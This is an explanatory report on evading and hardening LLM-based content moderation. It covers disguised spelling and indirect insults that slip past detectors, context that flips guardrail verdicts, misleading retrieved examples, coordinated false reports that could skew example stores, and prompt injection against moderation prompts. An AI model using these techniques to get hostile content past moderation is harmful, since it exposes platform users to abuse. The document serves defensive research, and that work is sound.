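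Three annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics rated the naturalness of the replies from 1 to 5. Indirect wording raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.20, but the surface changes lowered it to 3.59. An altered post is therefore more likely to look odd to another member, who might report it, than an indirect one, which looks like an ordinary comment.

### Whether every miss was a mistake

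An attack success rate is only as accurate as the judgment that the texts are toxic. Kang and colleagues used a separate toxicity judge, which they do not name, and then had annotators check the results. The annotators rated the final texts 3.97 out of 5 for harmfulness on average and agreed fairly well with each other, so most of the texts probably were hostile.

The annotators considered each reply together with the discussion it answered, but the detectors received only the reply. This makes indirect insults much harder to detect. The remark about school holidays, for example, is recognisable as an insult to someone who has read the tactical analysis, but on its own it appears to be only about the calendar. Some of the misses may therefore be sensible judgments of an isolated sentence.

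One of the paper's examples raises the same doubt. The discussion is about whether female graduates face discrimination when they look for work. In the first-stage reply, employers stop responding once they see that an applicant is a woman. In the second-stage reply, an employer with a single vacancy picks only the prettiest female student. The first reads like a complaint about discrimination, and the second could be either a sneer at women or a criticism of the employer. If the evaluation counted replies like these as toxic, a detector that labeled them safe was arguably right.

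The detectors' instructions may also have contributed to the misses. Kang and colleagues do not clearly report what prompt they gave the LLMs. The only detector prompt they print is for a model they trained as a defence, which they told to label a text safe if it was neutral, harmless or "semantically unclear". If GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini received similar instructions, they were following them when they labelled ambiguous remarks safe.

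The results on public datasets are another reason to suspect the prompt. GPT-5.4 missed half of the toxic posts in ToxiCN. Two years earlier, Xiao and colleagues had taken plain sentences from the same dataset, and GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.796 on them, which requires catching at least 60% of the offensive ones. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at reading Chinese. Xiao and colleagues' sentences were probably easier, because every offensive one contained a known swear word. But their prompt also asked GPT-4o directly whether each sentence was offensive, and that difference in wording might explain some of the gap.

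Kang and colleagues report no false positive rates for the seven detectors either. A detector that flagged every post would have an attack success rate of zero, so the low rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B could mean they recognize Chinese insults better, flag more posts of every kind, or both. An operator choosing between these models would need to test them on acceptable posts as well.

The increase between stages is more reliable than the overall level because the detectors and the method of judging toxicity stayed the same. However, the second stage produced 330 more toxic replies than the first, so the two averages cover different sets of texts. Indirect replies also depend more on the missing discussion, so withholding it may account for part of the nine-point increase. Rerunning the second-stage replies with the discussion included would show how much.

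Kang and colleagues say that limited access and computing power kept them from testing some newly released models. Later versions, such as the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 in ModerationBench, may miss fewer of these replies. But larger models do not necessarily miss fewer. Qwen3-8B missed 46.7% of the altered replies, while the 14-billion-parameter version missed 65.1% and the 32-billion-parameter version 51.0%.

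## How hostile text acts on the prompt itself

Altered spelling and indirect wording can mislead any classifier. When a model moderates through a prompt, a hostile post can also interfere with the rules, the examples and sometimes the written reasoning that its verdict depends on.

### Rules, examples and post as one text

The model receives the whole prompt as one continuous text, although its parts come from different people. On the football forum, the operator writes the rules, the examples come from past decisions, and a possibly hostile member writes the post. The model learns in training to treat some parts as instructions and others as material to judge, but this learned separation can fail.

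Even harmless extra text can change a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful chatbot requests, first alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts, about nine in ten of them from right to wrong, which implies its recall fell by about 19 percentage points.

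One passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and randomly chosen passages caused them too. On 1,569 harmless requests, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but two thirds of those changes corrected a wrong "unsafe" verdict. In both tests, the added text mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe". She and colleagues suggest that the models may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a longer input makes them less certain.

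They also told the models to ignore the passages. With this instruction, three of the five models changed fewer verdicts, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. An instruction in the prompt evidently does not separate the text to be judged from the text around it.

A member who surrounds an insult with paragraphs of harmless match commentary might benefit from the same effect. The study doesn't show how often this would work, since it used chatbot requests and nobody wrote the passages to evade detection.

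### When an altered post fetches the wrong examples

If software retrieves the labelled posts most similar to a new one, altered spelling in the new post may cause the embedding model to give it a misleading vector. The language model may then misread the post as well.

Suppose a member writes "You know less about football than my cat", which breaks the forum's rule against insults, and its vector is (12, 5). When the member disguises the spelling, the vector becomes (5, 12). The posts and numbers here are all invented:

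| Labelled post | Breaks the rules? | Vector | Similarity to the plain post | Similarity to the altered post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You have the tactical sense of a turnip" | Yes | (4, 3) | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| "Your brain was offside all night" | Yes | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| "Sory, on teh bus, whats the scroe?" | No | (3, 4) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| "GOOOAAAL!!!" | No | (0, 1) | 0.38 | 0.92 |

If the prompt has room for two examples, the system retrieves two insults for the plain post, but for the altered post it retrieves two harmless posts that resemble it only in their untidy spelling. These examples support the answer "No" for a post that the model may already struggle to read.

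In tests, retrieving prompt examples similar to the input has on the whole made models more resistant to altered text, though not on every task. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on six tasks, none of them moderation. Each prompt contained eight examples, either random or similar to the input. Overall, altered inputs reduced accuracy 4.87% less with similar examples than with random ones. The table shows the share of original accuracy lost on two of the tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. An embedding model chose the similar examples in the table.

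| Change to the input | Reviews, random examples | Reviews, similar examples | Sentences, random examples | Sentences, similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 37.3% | 33.0% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Replaced words | 43.7% | 33.0% | 75.6% | 83.0% |
| Replaced words chosen to fit the context | 68.4% | 56.3% | 97.9% | 98.1% |

Similar examples reduced the damage on film reviews but not on sentence pairs. With typing errors, retrieving examples by shared words led to a larger loss than using random examples on reviews (43.4%) but a smaller one on sentence pairs (68.7%). These figures combine errors in retrieval with errors in reading, so they don't show how often an alteration caused the wrong examples to be retrieved.

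In *Class-RAG*, a test closer to moderation, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) at Meta fine-tuned two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama to detect unsafe requests. One version also received the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones. They applied eight simple alterations and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

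Both versions scored 1.00 on plain text. Across the eight alterations, the version with retrieval averaged 0.93 and the version without it averaged 0.90. On a second test set, the averages were about 0.91 and 0.90, and retrieval made results slightly worse when the alteration merged or split words. Chen and colleagues' system always retrieves equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so an altered post cannot fill the prompt with examples of one label, as it did in the football illustration. This may partly explain why retrieval did little harm.

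### Errors in the stored decisions

A store of past decisions also includes some mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations and judged only 83.7% of them unsafe. If the stored examples had the same error rate, a prompt with 90 of them would contain about 15 mistakes, and a prompt with ten would have about an 83% chance of containing at least one.

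Because the sample was balanced across nine labels regardless of how often each occurs on Bluesky, the figure is not the platform's overall error rate. The researchers also judged each post without its thread, so they may have missed some insults that were clear in the conversation. A model that receives the stored post without its thread has the same problem, and even a correct decision can mislead it as an example if the reason for the decision is missing.

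To test how far wrong labels carry over into new verdicts, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in their store of examples and removed the explanations. The model then changed 99.5% of its "safe" verdicts on safe texts to "unsafe", but only 12.3% of its "unsafe" verdicts on unsafe texts to "safe". On this evidence, bad examples make a model wrongly flag safe texts much more easily than they make it miss unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying Llama model.

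That protection may not extend to other tasks. On film reviews, the more damaging of Yu and colleagues' two label-swapping attacks reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 95% to under 1% with similar examples, and from 93% to about 7% with random ones. Because the task has only two possible answers, accuracy near zero means the model gave the opposite answer almost every time, so it was following the examples closely. Replacing half the pool with unrelated text did far less harm, reducing accuracy on the same task by at most 7% of its original value.

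Both experiments used much worse labels than a platform is likely to have. Wu and colleagues describe a more ordinary problem, in which the model inherits the limits of a biased, outdated or narrow collection of examples. If a platform adds the model's verdicts to the collection, a mistaken verdict can also become an example for the next similar post.

Coordinated false reports could create such errors on purpose. Suppose rival fans report every post that defends the manager, and the forum's moderators wrongly uphold 5% of reports about acceptable posts. If they usually receive 40 of these reports a month, two acceptable posts enter the store as violations. If the campaign adds 1,000 reports, another 50 enter, all on the same subject. The moderators' error rate hasn't changed, but when another member defends the manager, most of the closest examples may be labelled "Yes".

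The effect would be strongest if the platform treated a large number of reports as proof of a violation, and weaker if people reviewed each post before it entered the store. So far, this argument rests only on how retrieval works. Both Chen et al. and Yu et al. changed labels directly and did not simulate reports, so their results do not show that anyone has skewed a real platform's store this way.

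### A benign framing as a premise for the reasoning

Suppose a member of the football forum writes something cruel about another and adds that the two are old friends who always talk like this. A model asked for the post's meaning may write that this is teasing between friends. The forum's note allows friendly teasing, so the model would then answer "No". Each step follows from the one before, but the first relies on a claim by the person whose post is under review.

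A model that answers without reasoning can also accept the claim as true. But when a model reasons first, the claim becomes part of its analysis of the post, and later steps build on it. Because reasoning tends to push scores towards 0 or 1, the violation may get a very low score and never reach a moderator. A human reviewer could look for earlier friendly exchanges between the two members, but the model can do this only if the prompt includes them.

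*Worse than Zero-shot?*, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with misleading evidence, starts from the observation that LLMs struggle to reason consistently when evidence conflicts or gives only one side, as often happens in politics. When a post's writer calls it a joke, a quotation or a warning, the moderating model also receives one-sided evidence, which may cause similar difficulty.

She et al. report results more favourable to reasoning. They ran gpt-oss-120b at low and high reasoning effort with the Wikipedia passages. High effort reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for responses. On requests, it also reduced the proportion of those changes that went from right to wrong, although the model still missed more harmful requests with the passages than without them. The smaller gpt-oss-20b reached its token limit before giving a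 verdict about 20% of the time.

More reasoning therefore helped slightly in this test. But the Wikipedia passages contained no claims about the request itself, whereas a framing is a claim about how to interpret the post. It is still unknown whether reasoning makes a model more or less likely to accept such a claim.

### Posts that read as instructions

The rules are vulnerable because a post can contain text that reads as an instruction to the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can affect any application that combines its own instructions with text from strangers, as moderation always does.

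*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences on tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. Defences that worked on some tasks often failed on others, and many failed against attacks that adapted to them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, were also vulnerable.

Their finding about similar tasks is the most relevant to moderation. If an application is supposed to summarise a document and the injected text is meant to make it display a phishing link, a defence can look for the mismatch between the two tasks. When both tasks aim at the same kind of output, that mismatch is missing, and the injected text works more like false information. Geng and colleagues consider this case fundamentally hard to defend against. Moderation comes close to it, since the operator and the hostile writer both want the model to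 label the post, but with different labels.

Blocking every post that looks like an instruction would not be a good solution, because forum members constantly tell each other what to do and may quote the rules in an argument. Geng and colleagues did not test moderation, so their results do not show how often an injected instruction would change a moderator's verdict. But they suggest that a defence's results on another task are a poor guide to how well it would protect a moderation prompt.

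### Experiments that vary both the prompt and the text

Few experiments compare several kinds of prompt on both original and altered text. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) says that systematic evidence comparing chain-of-thought and plain prompts on altered input is lacking. It tests both with seven kinds of change to characters, words and sentences, but in code generation rather than moderation.

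Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful test for moderation in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*. They altered 2,533 toxic Chinese sentences in eight ways and removed the results that people found hard to read, leaving about 20,000 texts. Nine models then judged the original and altered versions, with instructions in Chinese or English.

All nine models caught more of the altered texts with Chinese instructions than with English ones. GPT-4o's recall fell from 81% on plain sentences to 73% on altered ones with the Chinese prompt, and from 77% to 44% with the English prompt. An operator who compared the prompts only on plain text would have seen a four-point difference and missed the much larger one on altered text.

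As with CITA, the instructions may explain some of the misses, because both prompts told the model to label a sentence non-toxic if its meaning was unclear and it contained no insult or discrimination.

Yang and colleagues also compared the Chinese zero-shot prompt with one containing ten labelled examples of each kind of alteration, with a short explanation for every example. They did this for three kinds: splitting characters into parts, replacing words with the first letters of their pronunciation, and using emoji.

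| Model and prompt | Recall, split characters | Recall, first letters | Recall, emoji | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no examples | 56.0% | 41.7% | 59.4% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with examples | 81.8% | 86.4% | 79.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |

The examples raised recall by 15 to 45 percentage points, and the false positive rate stayed at or below 4%. According to the paper's summary, either examples or fine-tuning may make models flag many normal posts, but the false positive rate jumped to over 30% only with fine-tuning.

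The researchers appear to have measured the low false positive rates on harmless sentences that nobody had altered. A model that had learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of toxicity would do well on this test but flag harmless slang and wordplay on a real platform. This is a serious possibility, because native speakers' checks found that models with examples in the prompt had misunderstood between 30% and 73% of the altered texts checked, depending on the model and the alteration.

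In the Korean KOTOX study, Lee and colleagues prompted models to turn altered toxic posts into plain, neutral ones. Rewrites made with five examples were slightly closer to the desired text than those made with none, but they also scored higher for toxicity. The models had often recovered the original words without removing the hostility. Such rewrites fail to clean up the posts, but a moderator could use them to see what a post says.

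Some evidence also supports adding explanations to examples. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five older models with eight sets of deliberately tricky sentences. Accuracy was over 6% higher than with the baseline prompts. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same thing. These tasks require close reading but don't involve hostility or disguised spelling.

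None of these studies compares zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts on the same plain and altered posts. An operator can run that comparison on a few hundred labelled posts, as long as the altered set includes harmless posts as well as violations.

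## Defences that leave the model unchanged, compared with retraining

An operator who notices that disguised posts are getting through can try several fixes before retraining a model. They can use software to clean up the text, have a model restore the plain wording, add a prompt entry that explains the disguise, or send doubtful posts to a stronger model or a person.

### Cleaning up the text

The defence that uses the fewest resources is ordinary software that reverses common alterations before the text reaches the model. It replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, removes spaces inserted within words, shortens runs of repeated characters and turns digits back into the letters they stand for. Because it follows fixed rules, it needs no training and adds very little delay.

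Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested this on a small Polish safety classifier they had fine-tuned to detect hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They altered 520 chatbot requests in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's predictions changed. The classifier made five predictions per request. The F1 scores are averages over the five categories, and the score on unaltered text was 0.496.

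| Alteration | Predictions changed | Changed after clean-up | F1 | F1 after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0% | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Added spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated characters | 14.6% | 3.0% | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| Missing accent marks | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Several combined | 12.4% | 7.8% | 0.343 | 0.426 |
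| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0.405 | 0.473 |

On average, clean-up reduced the number of changed predictions from about 226 to about 78 out of 2,600. It worked perfectly on look-alike letters, which a simple table of replacements can reverse, and worst on combined alterations.

Górski and colleagues did not restore missing accent marks, because doing so means guessing. Without its mark, the Polish word "łaska" (mercy) is identical to "laska" (stick). The classifier still performed fairly well on unmarked text.

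These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The researchers made the alterations themselves and then reversed them, and the classifier had already been trained on three of the six kinds. They acknowledge that the test does not cover an attacker who adapts to the clean-up. Almost all the requests were harmful, so the test also could not show whether clean-up causes more harmless requests to be flagged. A prompted LLM might benefit less than this small classifier because LLMs can already read many altered words.

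Clean-up can also damage legitimate text. On the football forum, turning digits into letters would garble "Tuesday's kick-off moves to 7.45". Górski and colleagues' software therefore leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses alone. Replacing every Cyrillic letter would ruin a post in Russian, so a platform whose users write in different scripts should replace non-Latin letters only inside words otherwise written in the Latin alphabet. If the prompt included both the original and the cleaned text, the model could ignore a bad correction.

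### Restoring words from their sound

Fixed rules work badly when an altered word could stand for several others. This is common in Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, restore such words without training a model or writing a prompt. Their method has three steps:

1. Software links characters that sound the same or nearly the same, including sounds that speakers of some dialects merge.
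2. It searches the post for any string of characters that sounds like an entry in a list of toxic words.
3. For each match, a language model calculates the probability of the whole post with the original characters and with the toxic word in their place.

The third step uses this difference:

difference = log P(original post) − log P(restored post)

A negative difference means the restored post is more likely. If the two logarithms are −42 and −37, the difference is −5 and the software makes the replacement. If they are −30 and −41, the difference is 11 and the software leaves the post unchanged. The software makes the replacement with the most negative difference first, then recalculates the rest, because each correction changes the context for the others.

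The probability check is essential because ordinary words can sound like slang. The Chinese word for "clean", for example, sounds much like a slang word for a troll. On sentences from ToxiCloakCN with sound-alike characters, matching alone had a precision of 9.7%, so about nine in ten replacements were wrong. The check raised precision to 90.4% but lowered recall from 77.8% to 64.1%. These figures count restored characters, so they don't measure how much moderation would improve.

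Ma and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to restore the sentences with a short prompt. The models' F1 scores for restoring whole sentences were 0.16 and 0.20, compared with 0.70 for the new method. The comparison favoured the new method because its word list was a cleaned-up version of the one used to disguise the sentences, while the prompted models had no list. Any answer of a different length also counted as a failure. An operator who prompts a model to restore text could give it a similar list.

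With such a list, the method recovers disguised versions of known words but not new slang. It does not handle emoji. Ma and colleagues also found that allowing for dialect pronunciations caused some of the remaining errors, because more innocent words then match.

### Asking a model for the plain wording

An operator can also ask an LLM to rewrite a post in plain language before classifying it. *ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 real Chinese text messages. About three quarters involved fraud, gambling or pornography, and most of these were disguised. With an ordinary classification prompt, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 classified 62.8% of the messages correctly. Having the model first find and restore altered words, a reasoning procedure called CA-CoT, raised this to 81.5%, apparently without further training.

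New instructions alone produced that large improvement, but generating the extra text takes time. Huang and colleagues measured the delay in another test, where one fine-tuned model restored each message and a second classified it. Accuracy rose from 75.8% with the classifier alone to 83.4%, and the average delay rose from 0.67 to 1.42 seconds. The longer delay should be fine for a forum but might be too long for a live chat.

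Restoration can also go wrong, so that the classifier judges text the member never wrote. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, the study behind the KOTOX dataset, had models and people restore disguised neutral posts and scored the results from 0 to 100 for similarity to the original. GPT-4.1 scored 42 without examples and 53 with five. Three native speakers averaged 82, so the posts were still readable, but the model had lost much of their wording. GPT-4.1's scores of 16 and 23 in the same study come from a harder task, rewriting disguised toxic posts as plain neutral ones.

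Harmless posts use the same disguises. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) gives the example of Chinese users who write "I don't understand" with characters that literally mean "I'm not Miss Li". Others type the English word "eye" for "love" because it sounds like the Chinese word. Yang and colleagues note that people also use abbreviations and emoji to save time or show that they belong to a group. Unusual spelling is therefore weak evidence of hostility, and a prompt that tells the model to uncover a hidden insult can cause mistakes. Huang and colleagues' more careful restoration prompt tells the model to restore only what it is confident about, leave everything else unchanged and add no new details.

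In counter-speech, a member who quotes an insult to condemn it may blank out some letters to avoid repeating it in full. Restoration puts the insult back, and the model could then wrongly flag the post unless it applies the policy's exception for quotations. Ma and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested restoration but reported no separate results for such posts.

### Why indirect wording resists clean-up

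Clean-up software and searches for sound-alikes both work by detecting differences between what someone typed and the ordinary way of writing it. The forum member who answered a tactical analysis with "Ah, the school holidays must have started" spelled every word correctly, so clean-up software would leave the reply unchanged, and a search for sound-alikes would probably find no toxic word to restore.

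In the CITA evaluation by Kang and colleagues, even a clean-up that reversed every surface change would have lowered the detectors' average miss rate only from 69.5% to 68.4%.

An operator can ask the model to spell out what a post implies, but the model must make the same difficult inference to do so. A model prompted to look for hidden meanings may also find one in an innocent remark about the calendar. Including the thread and also asking for the most plausible harmless reading makes sense, though neither study of restoration tested this.

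### Updating the prompt after an attack

Once moderators understand a new disguise, they can explain it in the prompt. Suppose members of the football forum start calling each other "a Tuesday" to mean someone useless. The operator could add this entry:

- "A Tuesday", said of a person, means someone useless. The day of the week is harmless.
- "You're such a Tuesday": Yes.
- "Tuesday's kick-off moves to 7.45": No.

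The harmless example matters because ordinary posts will keep using the word.

The table uses Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini to compare adding examples with fine-tuning. It applies the model's average recall on three kinds of disguise, and its false positive rates, to 10,000 posts, 200 of which are violations disguised in one of these ways.

| Method | Violations caught | Wrong flags | Precision |
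|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 122 | 266 | 31% |
| Examples in the prompt | 179 | 391 | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on ten posts | 195 | 2,998 | 6% |

Fine-tuning caught 16 more violations than the prompt with examples but wrongly flagged about 2,600 more acceptable posts. One fine-tuned model flagged a post admiring someone who ran five kilometres every day, because the writer joked with emoji that their own leg would break. Using 20 or 40 training posts instead of ten did not reduce the problem. A larger set with plenty of harmless wordplay might reduce it, but someone would have to collect that set.

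The harmless test sentences were apparently unaltered, so an operator should also test new examples on harmless posts that use the same kind of altered spelling.

How long a disguise keeps working depends on how quickly someone notices it, collects examples and puts a fix in place. Editing a prompt can take minutes, but it shortens only the last of these steps. Google says its example-based system for adverts can start enforcing against a new pattern within days. But a disguise that nobody reports can go unnoticed for much longer, particularly if the system never passes the posts to a person or a capable model.

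### Cheap filters, LLMs and people

Large platforms often run a cheap filter first and send only suspicious posts to an LLM. The delivery company DoorDash uses this arrangement for chats between customers and couriers. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), an account by one of the company's engineers, describes a first version with three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast LLM checked the rest, and a slower, more precise LLM judged the 0.2% that still seemed suspicious.

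After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million results and used them to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two layers. The classifier answers within 300 milliseconds for most messages, while messages passed to the LLM can take up to three seconds. The LLM rates profanity, threats and sexual content from 0 to 5. If an abusive message from a customer scores at least 4 in two categories, the courier can cancel the order. People review severe or repeated offences.

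The system's response depends on how serious the message is. In a 2026 talk also titled *SafeChat*, Pereira explains that it censors a swear word but delivers the rest of the message, blocks an insult, and may cancel the order after a threat. A wrong flag for mild swearing therefore does less harm than if the system blocked every flagged message.

DoorDash's accounts differ on how much work the filter saves. The 2025 article says the classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, while QCon AI's *After It Works*, a description of another DoorDash talk, says about 90% of content never reaches the expensive layers. At about 4 million chat messages a day, the first figure would mean 8,000 LLM calls and the second 400,000. The figures may describe different periods, and the second covers DoorDash's wider moderation platform.

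The company also reports that low- and medium-severity incidents fell by 50% after launch. The company's before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes may have contributed. Neither of Pereira's accounts gives a recall or false positive rate for chat messages.

The main weakness of a layered system is that the LLM can't correct a mistake it never sees:

share of violations caught = share the filter passes on × share of those the LLM flags

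If the filter sends 95% of ordinary violations to the LLM and the LLM flags 90% of those, the system catches about 86%. If the filter sends only 40% of disguised violations, the system catches 36% at the same flagging rate, and even a perfect LLM would catch only 40%.

DoorDash ran into this problem with abbreviations. According to Pereira, the filter treated abusive messages containing them as safe, so it made no difference whether the LLM understood the abbreviations. Staff learned of the misses from complaints. The company then had to collect enough examples to retrain the filter, which is now in its ninth version. Pereira does not say how long this took.

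When staff noticed that many complaints were about disrespect, they added a disrespect category to the LLM's instructions. The abbreviations were harder to handle because they required retraining the filter, which does not follow written instructions. A layered system therefore loses some of the speed of prompt-based adaptation.

An operator can reduce this risk by lowering the filter's threshold, but this requires more LLM calls. The operator can also send the LLM a random sample of the posts that the filter has cleared. For DoorDash, sampling one message in a thousand would mean about 4,000 extra calls a day. The sample could reveal a common disguise before anyone reports it.

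### What retraining adds

Retraining can teach a model to recognise disguised text without lengthening the prompt or adding a step to restore the original wording, as it did for the classifiers trained on altered Korean posts.

Kang and colleagues tried to do the same for indirect insults. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on toxic posts generated by CITA and acceptable posts from public datasets, and called the result CITD. They compared CITD with the same Qwen 3 model fine-tuned on a mixture of five public datasets. The table shows each model's accuracy on those datasets' test posts, two thirds of which are toxic.

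| Test set | Trained on public posts | CITD |
|---|---|---|
| COLD | 90.8% | 88.8% |
| SWSR | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| SCCD | 84.9% | 93.7% |
| CNTP | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| ToxiCN | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Average | 90.8% | 92.0% |

CITD's average is about one point higher, but it would be slightly behind without SCCD, a cyberbullying dataset. CITD also did worse on CNTP, Yang and colleagues' collection of disguised posts, so the generated data did not improve detection of altered spelling there.

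Kang and colleagues do not report how well CITD detects new posts generated by CITA, the most relevant test, so its effect on the attack that motivated it is unknown. They also give no false positive rate. An accuracy of 92% means about 120 mistakes per 1,500 posts. The false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all of those were misses, to 24%, if all were wrong flags. A platform would need to know the actual rate to deploy CITD safely.

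Huang and colleagues' test on text messages shows the trade-offs more clearly because it measures false positives and delay. Every row except the last uses the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 62.8% | 69.5% | 16.0% | 0.65 s |
| Trained on labels | 75.8% | 79.2% | 6.8% | 0.67 s |
| Trained on labels, with more disguised messages | 80.6% | 85.1% | 6.4% | 0.68 s |
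| Restored first, then classified | 83.4% | 86.2% | 2.8% | 1.42 s |
| ReCAST | 86.6% | 89.5% | 2.8% | 0.71 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompt only | 92.2% | 94.1% | 2.4% | – |

ReCAST first trains the model to mark the altered words in a disguised message, name the kind of alteration, restore the text and classify it. A second stage trains it mainly to give only the category. In use, the model classifies the disguised message directly, without the delay of restoring it first. The two-stage training worked better than just adding 20,000 disguised messages to the training data, which suggests that the model benefits from learning what each disguise stands for.

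The false positive rates were measured on only 250 harmless messages, so 2.8% is seven mistakes. Most of ReCAST's false positives were genuine notices from banks and other financial firms. None of the 250 messages contained deliberate disguises, although some had typing errors or traditional characters. The test therefore gives little evidence of how often harmless messages with playful spelling would be wrongly flagged.

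Retraining also took much more preparation than writing a prompt. Huang and colleagues used 30,000 training messages, many of them generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and eight high-end graphics processors. A new kind of disguise might require more examples and another round of training.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given only a classification prompt, had the highest recall and the lowest false positive rate in the table. But it has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the researchers, who work for the telecoms company China Unicom, consider it too expensive to run on every text message. For a forum with a few thousand posts a day, a strong prompted model may be cheaper than building and maintaining a trained one. A phone network has more reason to train a small model and use the large one only for doubtful messages.
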